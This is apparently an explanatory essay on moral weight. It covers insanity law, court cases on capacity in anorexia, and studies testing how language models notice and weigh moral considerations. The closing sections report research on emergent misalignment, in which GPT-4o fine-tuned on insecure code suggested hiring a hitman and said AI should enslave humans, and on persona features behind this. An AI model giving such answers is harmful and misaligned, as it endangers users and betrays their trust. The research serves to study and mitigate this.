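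According to SCOTUSblog, Breyer counted 45 states that consider in some way whether an insane defendant is morally responsible, as do the federal government and the District of Columbia. Kansas is unusual, though the ruling leaves other states free to copy it. The traditional defence is also less uniform than Breyer's example suggests. In a state where the test is only whether the defendant knew his act was illegal, a man who killed because he believed a dog had ordered him to might be guilty, as in Kansas, if he knew that murder was a crime.

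### Consent to treatment

A doctor needs a patient's consent, and an adult capable of deciding may refuse treatment even if she will die without it. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso identified four abilities that American courts looked for, and later developed a structured interview to assess them, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. Suppose a woman with gangrene refuses to let surgeons amputate her foot.

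| Ability | What she would have to do |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Explain in her own words what gangrene is and what surgery would do |
| Appreciation | Accept that she has gangrene and that she could die of it |
| Reasoning | Compare the likely results of surgery and of refusing it |
| Expressing a choice | Say what she wants, and keep to it long enough for doctors to act |

Appreciation here means applying the facts to oneself. If the woman insists that her foot is only bruised, she lacks appreciation. If she agrees that she will probably die but says this doesn't matter much, she can still be judged to have all four abilities. *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* explains that the assessor is supposed to examine how a patient decides, not what she decides.

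The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, does not mention appreciation, as Tan and her colleagues point out in *Decision-Making as a Broader Concept*. It requires a person to be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it in making the decision, and communicate the result. Someone lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do one of these things. The Act also forbids inferring incapacity merely from an unwise decision. A court must therefore distinguish a patient who cannot weigh the prospect of her own death from one who has weighed it and decided unwisely.

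### Patients who knew they might die

People with anorexia nervosa restrict what they eat, sometimes until they die. Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006), in *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents about refusing treatment. The patients also took the MacCAT-T and filled in five questionnaires about their symptoms.

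The patients with anorexia whom Tan and colleagues studied generally did well on the MacCAT-T. Grisso and Appelbaum report in *Appreciating Anorexia* (2006) that most patients understood the illness and its possible consequences, had no trouble reasoning about treatment, and neither denied the disorder nor held distorted beliefs about what treatment would do. Yet some said they knew they might die and would rather die than lose their identity or feel disgusting. Tan and colleagues concluded that anorexia can change people's values in ways that undermine competence but that traditional tests do not detect.

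These patients resemble Paul, though the evidence is limited. Ten young women are too few for statistics, and Vollmann (2006) reports in *But I Don't Feel It* that the interviews also showed the illness could affect concentration, beliefs and thinking. A patient whose attention keeps returning to her next meal may know the risk of death but rarely think about it. She may also make a factual mistake about her future by expecting to feel disgusting for the rest of her life.

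A later study by Elzakkers and colleagues, of 70 women with an average age of 27, found many more patients whose capacity seemed impaired. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* reports that clinicians judged 46 to have full capacity and 24 to have diminished capacity, while the MacCAT-T produced similar totals of 43 and 25. This standard test can therefore detect impairment in some patients with anorexia, but the similar totals do not show that either method measures how much importance a patient gives to death.

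### A trump card

The English courts faced the problem in the case of E, a 32-year-old former medical student. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v E & Others* (2012), she was intelligent and articulate, but had eaten no solid food for over a year and taken in no calories for two months. Doctors had detained her about ten times in six years. Her parents and the people treating her thought she should now die in comfort.

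Mr Justice Peter Jackson ruled that E lacked capacity and that doctors should feed her, by force if necessary. The Independent's *Judge rules that anorexic woman should be fed against will* quotes him as saying that her compulsion to keep out calories had become "the card that trumps all others". A trump card is more than a heavy weight, because nothing can outweigh it. Even Paul would send the van tonight if waiting saved little enough, so the saving is not a trump card for him. If no stakes, however high, could change E's refusal, it is doubtful that she was weighing her death at all.

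The word "compulsion" may also refer to a loss of control. *Problems of Control* notes that patients in the interviews by Tan and colleagues reported serious difficulty eating and accepting treatment even when they wanted to. Like the weak-willed manager, a woman who wants to eat but can't has judged the matter correctly. Severe anorexia may involve both a distorted sense of what matters and a loss of control, and the judge did not need to separate them to find that E lacked capacity.

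The case of Ms X, who had anorexia and drank heavily, suggests a way of testing whether someone is weighing the relevant facts. 39 Essex Chambers' *Table of Anorexia Cases* (2024) quotes the judgment, in which two experts thought she could weigh up the decision about drinking. She seemed to choose when to drink more and when to drink less as events changed. The court found that she could not make decisions about treatment for anorexia, though it held that force-feeding her was not in her best interests. The test is whether a person's choices respond to circumstances, so an assessor can use it without deciding what the right choice would be. It is not decisive, because a principled refusal may be as inflexible as a refusal by someone who cannot weigh the facts.

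### The comparison with moral weight

E's life and health were mainly her own concern, so if she misjudged their weight, her mistake was prudential. The comparison with moral weight is still useful because in both cases someone can know what will happen and give it far too little importance. The patients' answers make it more believable that a person could know about another's suffering and undervalue it in the same way, but they don't show that anyone does. A patient who gives her own death little weight may care deeply about everyone else's, and might side with Irene without hesitation.

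Prudential mistakes are also harder to identify, since people may reasonably want different things from their own lives. A mountaineer who accepts a high risk of death has not obviously made a mistake. But a patient who recovers from anorexia may look back and say she had her priorities wrong, which is evidence of error that moral cases lack. Cave and Tan (2017), in *Severe and Enduring Anorexia Nervosa in the Court of Protection*, cite a study in which about 31 per cent of patients with anorexia had recovered after 9 years and 63 per cent after 22, and they mention evidence that many coerced patients were later grateful. Paul might never change his mind about the pain, and if he did, the patient would still have suffered for his mistake.

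The two branches of law therefore treat rather similar failures in opposite ways. The courts held Kjeldsen responsible even though he did not respond normally to his knowledge of what the blow would do. E also knew what starvation would do, but the court took the decision away from her. A practical reason for the difference is that excusing people who care nothing for their victims would release them from blame for harming others, while overriding a patient who can't weigh her own death may save her life.

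### Whose weights should count?

The main objection to any test of weighing is that an assessor who disagrees with a patient's values may declare her unable to weigh. *The ability to value* explains that judging capacity by the content of a patient's values breaks the principle that clinicians should not decide which values are correct. Critics cited in *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* add that some assessments are circular because they infer incapacity from the anorexia itself. Doctors made much the same mistake when they diagnosed moral insanity from bad conduct.

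Judges have sometimes given the critics good reason to worry. According to Hill Dickinson's *Anorexia nervosa and capacity*, another patient, whom the court called Beatrice, understood that she might die, but Mr Justice Mostyn saw nothing to weigh in favour of starvation. If nothing can count in favour of refusing food, every refusal will look like a failure to weigh. But he also had other evidence, including her near-delusional belief that she was overweight when she was skeletal, which was a factual mistake.

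Doctors also disagree about whether patients with anorexia have mental capacity. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed 223 physicians in three countries using a written case. The share who thought such patients lacked capacity was 23 per cent in Japan, 32 per cent in the United Kingdom and 35 per cent in the United States. Those who found incapacity put more emphasis on pathological values (values distorted by the illness), so the result may depend partly on which doctor a patient sees.

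Defenders of the English test reply that a person does not fail it just by having unusual values. A BMJ blog points out that a Jehovah's Witness who refuses treatment keeps the right to decide unless an impairment of the mind or brain interferes with her capacity. This protects religious minorities, but it helps less with anorexia, where everyone agrees that the patient is ill and the dispute is about whether the illness has taken away her ability to choose. The case of Q, a woman with severe bulimia, is more reassuring. A judge found that she had capacity to refuse treatment for dangerously low potassium, although her refusal was unwise and likely to hasten her death.

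Tan and colleagues try to distinguish pathological values from merely unusual ones by their connection with the disorder. An assessor could ask whether a patient's indifference to death began with the anorexia and whether it faded during earlier recoveries. This is a better test than whether the assessor shares the patient's priorities. But healthy people also change their values after a serious event, such as a religious conversion or the death of a child. A woman who has been ill since the age of ten may also have no earlier adult values to compare with her present ones.

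The conflict may also lie within the patient's own values. *The ability to value* notes that many patients want very much to be thin and also don't want to die. An assessor can explore how a patient deals with this conflict without telling her which value should take priority. This works less well for a patient who sincerely no longer cares whether she lives.

It would be hard to remove values from the assessment altogether. Charland (2007), in *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence*, agrees with Tan and colleagues that some notion of pathological value is necessary, while Grisso and Appelbaum think Tan's work could develop the existing idea of appreciation without adding a new test. Vollmann goes further, reporting the argument that focusing on cognitive abilities is itself a choice about what matters. This seems right, but it doesn't entitle assessors to use whatever values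 they like. They can at least say which value they think the illness has distorted, give evidence from the patient's history, and confine their finding to one decision. Cave and Tan similarly argue that a patient who can't decide about nutrition may still be able to decide about the end of her life. They also warn courts against relying on the same expert in every case.

Even a patient who passes the weighing test may not be free to refuse food. Section 63 of the Mental Health Act 1983 allows doctors to treat a detained patient's mental disorder without her consent, including by artificial feeding. The Court of Protection, which decides for people who lack capacity, considered these powers in *Re Patricia (MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005)* (2026). The judgment supports the view that the court cannot intervene in treatment given under the 1983 Act, as Hill Dickinson's *Court of Protection considers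 interaction between Mental Health Act and Mental Capacity* explains. A patient like Patricia would have to challenge her doctors through judicial review, where judges could consider her human rights.

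## How well language models identify and weigh moral considerations

A doctor can ask a patient who refuses food how she reached her decision, and compare her answer with what she cared about before she fell ill. A language model will also explain itself when asked, but because it learned to predict text from a vast number of explanations that people wrote, it may give a good explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to test whether models notice what matters in a situation and give it the right weight.

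### Good answers and the reasons for them

Haas and colleagues (2026), including researchers from Google DeepMind, argued in *Nature* that existing tests of moral performance don't establish moral competence, which depends on whether a model's acceptable answers come from the right considerations. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from what they say on a particular occasion. We usually infer what people know from what they say. Freire and colleagues think this inference is unsafe with language models, because a model can say the right thing about a case without the understanding or concern that a person's answer would normally reflect.

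Suppose a hospital wants a model to help decide who receives donated organs. If the model handled last year's cases well, the hospital can expect it to do well on similar ones. The hospital has less reason to trust it with a case nobody foresaw, unless its earlier answers depended on the right moral considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where one of the *Nature* authors works, describes three difficulties in finding out whether a model's answers depend on such considerations.

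One difficulty in testing models, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, is that a model may be copying moral reasoning from its training text. That text contains the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so a good answer about a runaway trolley is weak evidence that the model can reason morally. Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on new cases, and give a deliberately strange example about artificial insemination and complicated family relationships.

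Moral cases also have many details, only some of which matter. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Researchers can therefore change one detail at a time and see whether a model's answer changes when it should. In the delivery case, a competent model might change its verdict if the saving fell from 2,000 pounds to 200, but not if the van were a different colour. Haas and colleagues add that models are brittle. In one study, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

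Better-designed cases do less to solve the remaining difficulty, pluralism. UAB Reporter attributes it to morality varying between cultures and areas of life, which may call for different tests in different places. Freire and colleagues attribute it to the models themselves, which can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks and may have no settled one. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models' judgments matched people's when people largely agreed with one another. When people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of opinion and gave reasons based on a narrower set of values. A test made up mostly of cases on which people agree could therefore make a model look better at judging moral weight than it is. Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap substantially by prompting models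 to consider more values, so the models seem to have had knowledge of the missing values without using it.

### What most evaluations have measured

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgements of online workers or experts.

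A verdict is the fourth of the five steps from the facts to the act, so a wrong verdict could come from a mistake at any earlier step. Someone can also reach the right verdict despite a mistake. If waiting saved the company only 200 pounds, Paul and Irene would both send the van tonight, and a test that recorded only their verdicts would miss the enormous difference in the weights they assign.

Twenty-eight of the papers in the survey checked whether a model judged similar cases consistently, and 23 tested what Snoswell and colleagues call moral sensitivity. They describe it both as identifying which facts deserve attention and as weighing the morally relevant features of a case. These are separate steps, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

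Snoswell and colleagues were most concerned that almost all the papers they surveyed used scenarios whose writers had already picked out the morally relevant features for the model. Writers tend to leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "save" that show what is at stake. The file on the delivery has the same fault, because it mentions little besides the pain and the money. In a real office, the pain might appear once, in a note between the parking instructions and the van's service record. Snoswell and colleagues counted only one paper that had given models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered.

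### A hundred points, judged by the public

Kilov and colleagues, a team that included the survey's three authors, tried to test the steps separately. They gave each model a short case and asked it to list the morally relevant features, divide 100 points of importance among them, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgement, and say what else it would need to know. The first two tasks correspond to seeing which facts are relevant and weighing them, and the fourth to reaching a verdict. The study did not test whether a model would act on its judgement.

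The first experiment used 12 cases from earlier papers and six models that newer ones have since replaced. Twenty-two members of the public also answered some of the cases each, and the researchers kept the best of the four to six human answers to each case. Another 590 people then judged the answers. Each made five comparisons, reading two anonymous answers to the same case and deciding which was better on each of the five questions.

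Kilov and colleagues turned these comparisons into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates competitors' strength from the results of their contests, much as chess ratings do. They set the human answers at 0, so a language model with a positive score tended to beat them. A score of *b* means the language model would win a proportion 1/(1 + e^−*b*) of its contests with the human answers. For example, a score of −0.34 gives 1/(1 + 1.405), or about 42 per cent.

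The second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished accounts of everyday situations. The researchers removed morally loaded language and left in irrelevant details, so the models had to work out what mattered. They collected new human answers, added answers from professional philosophers, and recruited 586 new judges. The table converts the scores into the percentage of contests each model would win against the hand-picked public answers. "Level" means the difference was not statistically significant.

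| Model | Features, published cases | Weights, published cases | Features, new cases | Weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 57 | level | level |
| o1 | 56 | 56 | level | level |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 54 | 41 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54 | level | 47 | level |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | level | level | 45 | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 | level | level | level | level |

Three models weighed moral considerations better than humans did on the published cases, and none did worse. On the new cases, no model did better than humans and two did worse. Kilov and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations may have overestimated models because the models didn't have to work out what was relevant.

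The differences are modest, though. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the worst performer on the new cases, would have won about two contests in five. The researchers compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers, so an ordinary person's answer might have lost to most of the models in both experiments. GPT-4o may also have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had used it to rewrite the new cases.

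The two experiments are also hard to compare directly. Each used human answers as the zero point, but different people wrote the answers for each experiment. Most judges in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada, while most in the second lived in the United Kingdom. Some of the apparent fall could therefore be due to better human answers or different judges.

In the table, the models' scores on the new cases are nearly the same for weighing features as for finding them, which is another reason for caution about the weights. The judges had to assess how well each answer weighted the features it had identified, but if an answer left out the patient's pain, its weights would probably look wrong whatever they were. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that performance on the early questions affected the later ones, and suggest giving every system the same inputs at each stage.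 Until someone does that, the poor results on the new cases are better evidence that models missed the relevance of some facts than that they made Paul's mistake.

Lay judges also set the standard for what counted as good weighting. If most of them gave animals' pain too few points, a model that did the same would win. On average, about 73 per cent of the judges sided with the majority on a given question. With roughly nine to twelve judges for each comparison, random answers would have produced majorities of a little over 60 per cent.

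The philosophers scored no better than the public on any of the five questions. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't improve people's judgement of everyday cases, or perhaps it does and the judges could not recognise the improvement. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because its only measure of good weighting was the judges' opinions.

### Does a good list show good judgement?

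Chiu and colleagues introduced the benchmark MoReBench in 2025. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a marking scheme by professional philosophers. In *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present it as a test of "procedural and pluralistic moral reasoning", meaning that it examines how a model reasons and allows for more than one moral outlook. Each scheme has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted by importance. For the delivery case, one criterion might be that the answer considers how severe the patient's pain will be. Another AI model decides, yes or no, whether each answer meets each criterion.

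On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the leading models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a surprisingly low 68 to 72 per cent. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores are misleading because the philosophers had listed everything a good answer might mention, while the models had written essays. A sensible essay concentrates on the main points, so it will leave out some items on any long list. Lazar also co-wrote the survey and the study with the lay judges, so he is partly arguing against the pessimism of his own earlier work.

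Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the models the philosophers' task of writing marking schemes. According to the AI judge that MoReBench uses, the same three models' schemes captured between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the content of the human schemes. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, the researchers also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's scheme and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. They had chosen dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, so the ratio of model-only to philosopher-only points might be higher for other dilemmas. However, GPT-5.4 helped to decide which points were unique, and its own ratio was the most favourable.

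These results are strong evidence that the models know which considerations are relevant, but much weaker evidence about how well they weigh them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, captured 86.2 per cent of the philosophers' content in its marking schemes, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Yet its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 53.5, compared with 71.9 for Gemini. Writing a good marking scheme therefore doesn't seem to show good moral judgement overall, since by that measure a very small model would judge about as well as a leading one. Many models probably know the relevant considerations, but few use them well. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a scheme shows what a model knows, while writing an answer requires it to organise that knowledge.

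The capture score also has no obvious penalty for listing too much. Someone who copied out every fact in the delivery file and added "consider whether this matters" would get credit for capturing the patient's pain. So would Paul, who has never denied that the pain is relevant. The judge checked whether a model's scheme contained the philosophers' point, not whether it gave the point similar importance. This part of the study therefore tests the second step, seeing which facts are relevant, and leaves the third largely untested. EVR, the patient with a damaged frontal lobe, could also list options very well but could not choose among them.

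Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own rules. When they rewrote these in more general terms, the models' original answers gained 18.4 points on average, so the marking accounted for part of the models' poor performance. But an answer can still meet a more general criterion by mentioning the right consideration without weighing it. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) likewise object that a model may gain marks on MoReBench for listing considerations it never uses and lose them for reasoning it leaves implicit. They add that adjusting scores for length can reward very short answers that reveal little of the reasoning.

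Suppose one answer to the delivery case says that the patient will be in agony, that the company promised to supply her, and that 2,000 pounds is a lot of money, then concludes that the van should wait. Another mentions only the agony and the money and concludes that the van should go. The first may score higher even though the considerations it lists seem to support the opposite conclusion. MoReBench already contains the philosophers' ratings of each criterion's importance, so researchers could ask models to rate the same criteria and compare the two sets of ratings. This would test how models weigh considerations without requiring them to find the right ones first, although the philosophers' ratings might also be wrong.

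### Testing consistency without a right answer

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests whether a model's decisions fit together, whatever moral outlook they express, and so avoids choosing a standard of good judgement. The researchers placed nine models in three scripted scenes, each ending in a decision to act or not, and considered either choice defensible. In one, a technical-support agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already declined one because of her budget. In another, an agent detected a leak at an industrial plant and had instructions to wait for legal review. In the third, a customer of a financial company asked what it did with her data, and the agent was supposed to send her a link instead of explaining.

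They proposed four conditions that a coherent decision-maker must meet. The table applies them to an imaginary model running the delivery office.

| Condition | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Choose the same way when the wording of the file changes and the facts don't |
| Monotonicity | As the pain gets worse, either keep to its choice or move steadily in one direction |
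| Decisiveness | Make the same choice nearly every time it reads the same file |
| Pareto viability | Send the van if everyone involved wants it to go and everyone in authority allows it |

A perfect score on each condition is 1. In a hypothetical example of the stability score, a model reads five versions of the delivery file 100 times each. The versions differ only in wording. The model sends the van 90 times after reading the first version, and 80, 70, 60 and 50 times after the others.

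1. The average rate is 0.70. The five rates differ from it by 0.20, 0.10, 0, -0.10 and -0.20. Squaring these differences, adding them up and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.025.
2. Some of that variation would occur by chance even if the wording had no effect. The expected amount is 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100, or 0.0021, and subtracting it leaves 0.0229.
3. The largest variance that five rates can have is 0.30, which occurs when the model always sends the van after reading three versions and never after reading the other two, or the reverse. Dividing 0.0229 by 0.30 gives 0.076.
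4. The square root of 0.076 is about 0.28, so the stability score is 1 - 0.28, or 0.72.

Libert and colleagues repeat the first three steps at five levels of severity and average the results before taking the square root. If the model behaved the same way at every level, it would score 0.72, which seems fairly good for a model whose chance of sending the van falls from 90 to 50 per cent when someone rewrites the file. Its decisiveness score is lower, at 1 - 4 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.16, because a model that sends the van 70 per cent of the time is not very predictable. The overall score is the geometric mean of all four scores, so this model would get 0.58 if it were perfect on the other two conditions.

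The real models' overall scores, averaged over the three scenes, ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. For eight of the nine, rewording alone changed how often they acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scene. Claude Sonnet 4.6's largest change was 99 points, so it almost always acted on one version of a scene and almost never on another that described the same situation. A high score in one scene did not ensure a high score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the question about data.

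A 99-point shift in a model's choices can come from a small change in how it weighs moral considerations. In scenes with two defensible choices, the reasons on each side may be nearly equal. If a model gave one side 51% of the weight and the other 49%, a rewording that moved 2% of the total weight to the other side would reverse every decision. This would still be a fault, because the rewording should not change the weighing at all, but it would be a much smaller fault than the 99-point figure suggests.

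The same models responded more sensibly to changes in what was at stake. Of the 27 combinations of model and scene, only five scored below 0.9 for monotonicity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade to the elderly customer 96 per cent of the time when it cost very little and 2 per cent of the time when it cost half her monthly pension. That is what we would expect from a system that weighs cost against benefit. Many of the other high scores are weaker evidence, because a model that ignores the stakes also gets a perfect monotonicity score.

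The researchers recorded only what the models did, so we can't tell from their method which step went wrong. A model that acts differently after a rewording may have overlooked a relevant fact the second time, given it a different weight, or drawn a different conclusion from the same weights. The method also can't detect a consistent mistake. Paul would do very well on these tests. He would keep the van back whatever the wording, change his mind once if the pain became terrible enough, and send it if the company wanted it to go as much as the patient did. In the scene about data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always explained the policy and Kimi K2.6 usually followed the instruction to send a link, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. Libert and colleagues intended this because they wanted a minimum requirement that people with different values could share.

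They suggest two explanations for the instability, both consistent with the results. Models may have fairly settled priorities that the wording partly obscures, in which case training could help by teaching them to ignore the wording. Or they may have no underlying priorities, and each decision may depend on the exact words that precede it. The people who deploy a model would then have to rely on outside safeguards.

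Emotional context that is irrelevant to a case can also influence models. Zhu and Lazar mention a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, which found that such context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. Nearly equal reasons are therefore a less plausible explanation for these shifts. The study mainly concerns the second step, because a model that changes its judgement for this reason has in effect treated an irrelevant detail as relevant, which is the reverse of overlooking the patient's pain.

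### Putting wrongs in order

Anyone who assigns points to moral considerations by importance also ranks them. Suppose Irene gives a night of severe pain 60 points, a broken promise 30 and a small waste of money 10. She must then judge the pain worse than the broken promise, the broken promise worse than the waste, and the pain worse than the waste. Judgements that fit together in this way are called transitive. If someone judged the waste worse than the pain but kept the other two judgements, no set of points could fit all three.

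Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for transitivity. They showed each model short descriptions of two wrongs, such as one involving harm and one involving disloyalty, and asked which was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven moral principles at six levels of severity. Each model judged every pair at each level twice, with the order reversed the second time, producing 12 sets of choices per model and 60 altogether. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to isolating the third step, because the models only had to compare how much two things mattered.

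Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers recorded the probability of each answer and applied three standards. The easiest required a single ranking that the model followed at least half the time on every pair, and 36 of the 60 sets met it. The strictest required the model to follow its ranking at least nine times in ten, and 8 sets met it. The third let a model switch between several rankings, as a person with mixed feelings might, if each ranking was transitive, and 13 sets met it.

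The models passed the easiest standard in 36 of 60 sets, much better than chance, although Wasson and colleagues stress the failures. Seven principles form 21 pairs, which gives 2,097,152 possible patterns of preference, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking. A model that favoured one side of each pair at random would therefore pass the easiest standard about once in 416 attempts. The models' choices clearly have some order, even if the models seldom follow it firmly. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the easiest standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the strictest in six.

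The ranking often depended on which wrong came first in each pair, which is morally irrelevant. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the pairs changed the ranking or the way in which the choices failed to form one. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but ranked it second from the bottom when the researchers reversed the pairs. A change in ranking between levels of severity would be easier to defend, because holists expect a consideration's weight to vary with circumstances, and a serious betrayal may well be worse than a slight bruise.

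Averaging can hide this instability. Suppose a model judges harm worse than disloyalty 90 per cent of the time when harm comes first and 30 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average of 60 per cent looks like a mild but settled view that harm is worse, although the model reversed its judgement when the order changed. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a transitive ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that average ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Researchers who average a model's choices, for example between lives, before inferring its values could also mistake an unstable judgement for a settled one.

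A model with perfectly transitive rankings could still give pain far too little weight, as Paul does. The failures are also less serious than they look, since people's moral choices can reverse when the order of the options changes. The researchers used the first word of each answer and ran the models without reasoning beforehand. Models that reason first sometimes reach different conclusions, so they might produce steadier rankings. People might also be less consistent if they had to answer instantly.

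## Does greater ability bring better values in AI models?

AI systems may make better decisions as they learn more and reason better, because many bad decisions come from mistakes of fact. But Paul, the delivery manager who gives a patient's pain 10 points out of 100, has his facts right and still gives the pain too little weight. More ability might show him his mistake, or it might only make him better at saving the company money.

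### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that ability guarantees nothing about values. According to his orthogonality thesis, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. He imagined a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on an island, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

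Nick Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and argued that almost any level of it could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he thought Derek Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could be an excellent planner, whether or not we call him irrational.

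The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom noted in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a particular goal would be easy. It also leaves open which goals training usually produces, so someone could accept the thesis and still expect nearly every model trained on human writing to have fairly decent values.

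The thesis is about goals, so it bears more directly on moral concern than on moral weight. A machine that cared only about paperclips might know that the patient's pain deserves 90 points and use this knowledge only to predict what Irene will do. It would resemble the indifferent manager, who judges correctly but has no motivation to send the van.

### Would a sufficiently intelligent agent discover morality?

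The opposing view is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and follow them. The argument needs three premises.

1. There are moral truths that reasoning can discover.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Anyone who fully grasps a moral truth will act on it.

Hume's argument, if it works, refutes the first premise. Bostrom thought his thesis could be true even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them. An agent might plan superbly but lack another faculty needed to grasp such truths, in which case the second premise is false. Or it might grasp them and be motivated by them, but act on a stronger desire. The third premise is also stronger than motivational internalism, which allows for the weak-willed manager.

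Bostrom's reply to the second premise depends partly on his defining intelligence as skill at planning, which leaves out moral insight. An opponent could answer that planning skill and moral insight are hard to separate in practice. A machine that has to predict people must understand why pain matters to them, and a language model learns about planning and morality from much the same text. This is plausible, but understanding why pain matters to other people is different from caring about their pain, and the ideally coherent Caligula understands his victims very well without caring that they suffer.

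### Training a model to write insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe a result they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for programming help with a reply consisting only of code with a security flaw. The replies did not mention the flaw.

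As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new programming tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and told another user that AI should enslave humans. Across eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were harmful, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

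They trained other models on different examples to find out what had caused it. None of the three alternatives in the table produced similar behaviour.

| Training examples | Explanation they tested |
|---|---|
| Similar requests, answered with secure code | Any extra training on code has this effect |
| Replies that comply with harmful requests | The model has only lost its habit of refusing |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | The flawed code itself is the cause |

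The last comparison is the most informative because the code was the same and only the request differed. Giving flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is helpful, but slipping it to someone who trusts you is a betrayal. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the training examples seem to reveal. They got a similar effect by training on nearly 15,000 number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. Numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often in these sequences. The effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training examples.

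More capable models were more susceptible. Weaker models gave almost no harmful answers, but GPT-4o gave them about 20 per cent of the time and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50 per cent. (OpenAI has since replaced both.) Another group found that larger models gave harmful answers more often in most model families, though not in Google's Gemma. More capable models may draw broader lessons from the same examples. These results do not show that capable models have worse values to begin with, because the original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. The researchers also chose questions likely to reveal the problem, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often it would appear in ordinary use.

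The article reports no scores on general tests of knowledge or reasoning, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned models became less able as well as less decent. The models trained on insecure code differed markedly from the comparison models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. But a model could do badly on that test because it had lost knowledge or because it had become willing to mislead people. Betley and colleagues filtered out incoherent answers, so the harmful answers they counted were not gibberish.

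### Learning to play a villain

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for an explanation inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text.

1. They recorded the features of GPT-4o on the same questions before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice.
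2. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active.
3. They strengthened each of these artificially in the original model to see whether harmful answers appeared.
4. They kept the ten with the greatest effect, and found that weakening them in the fine-tuned models made harmful answers less common.

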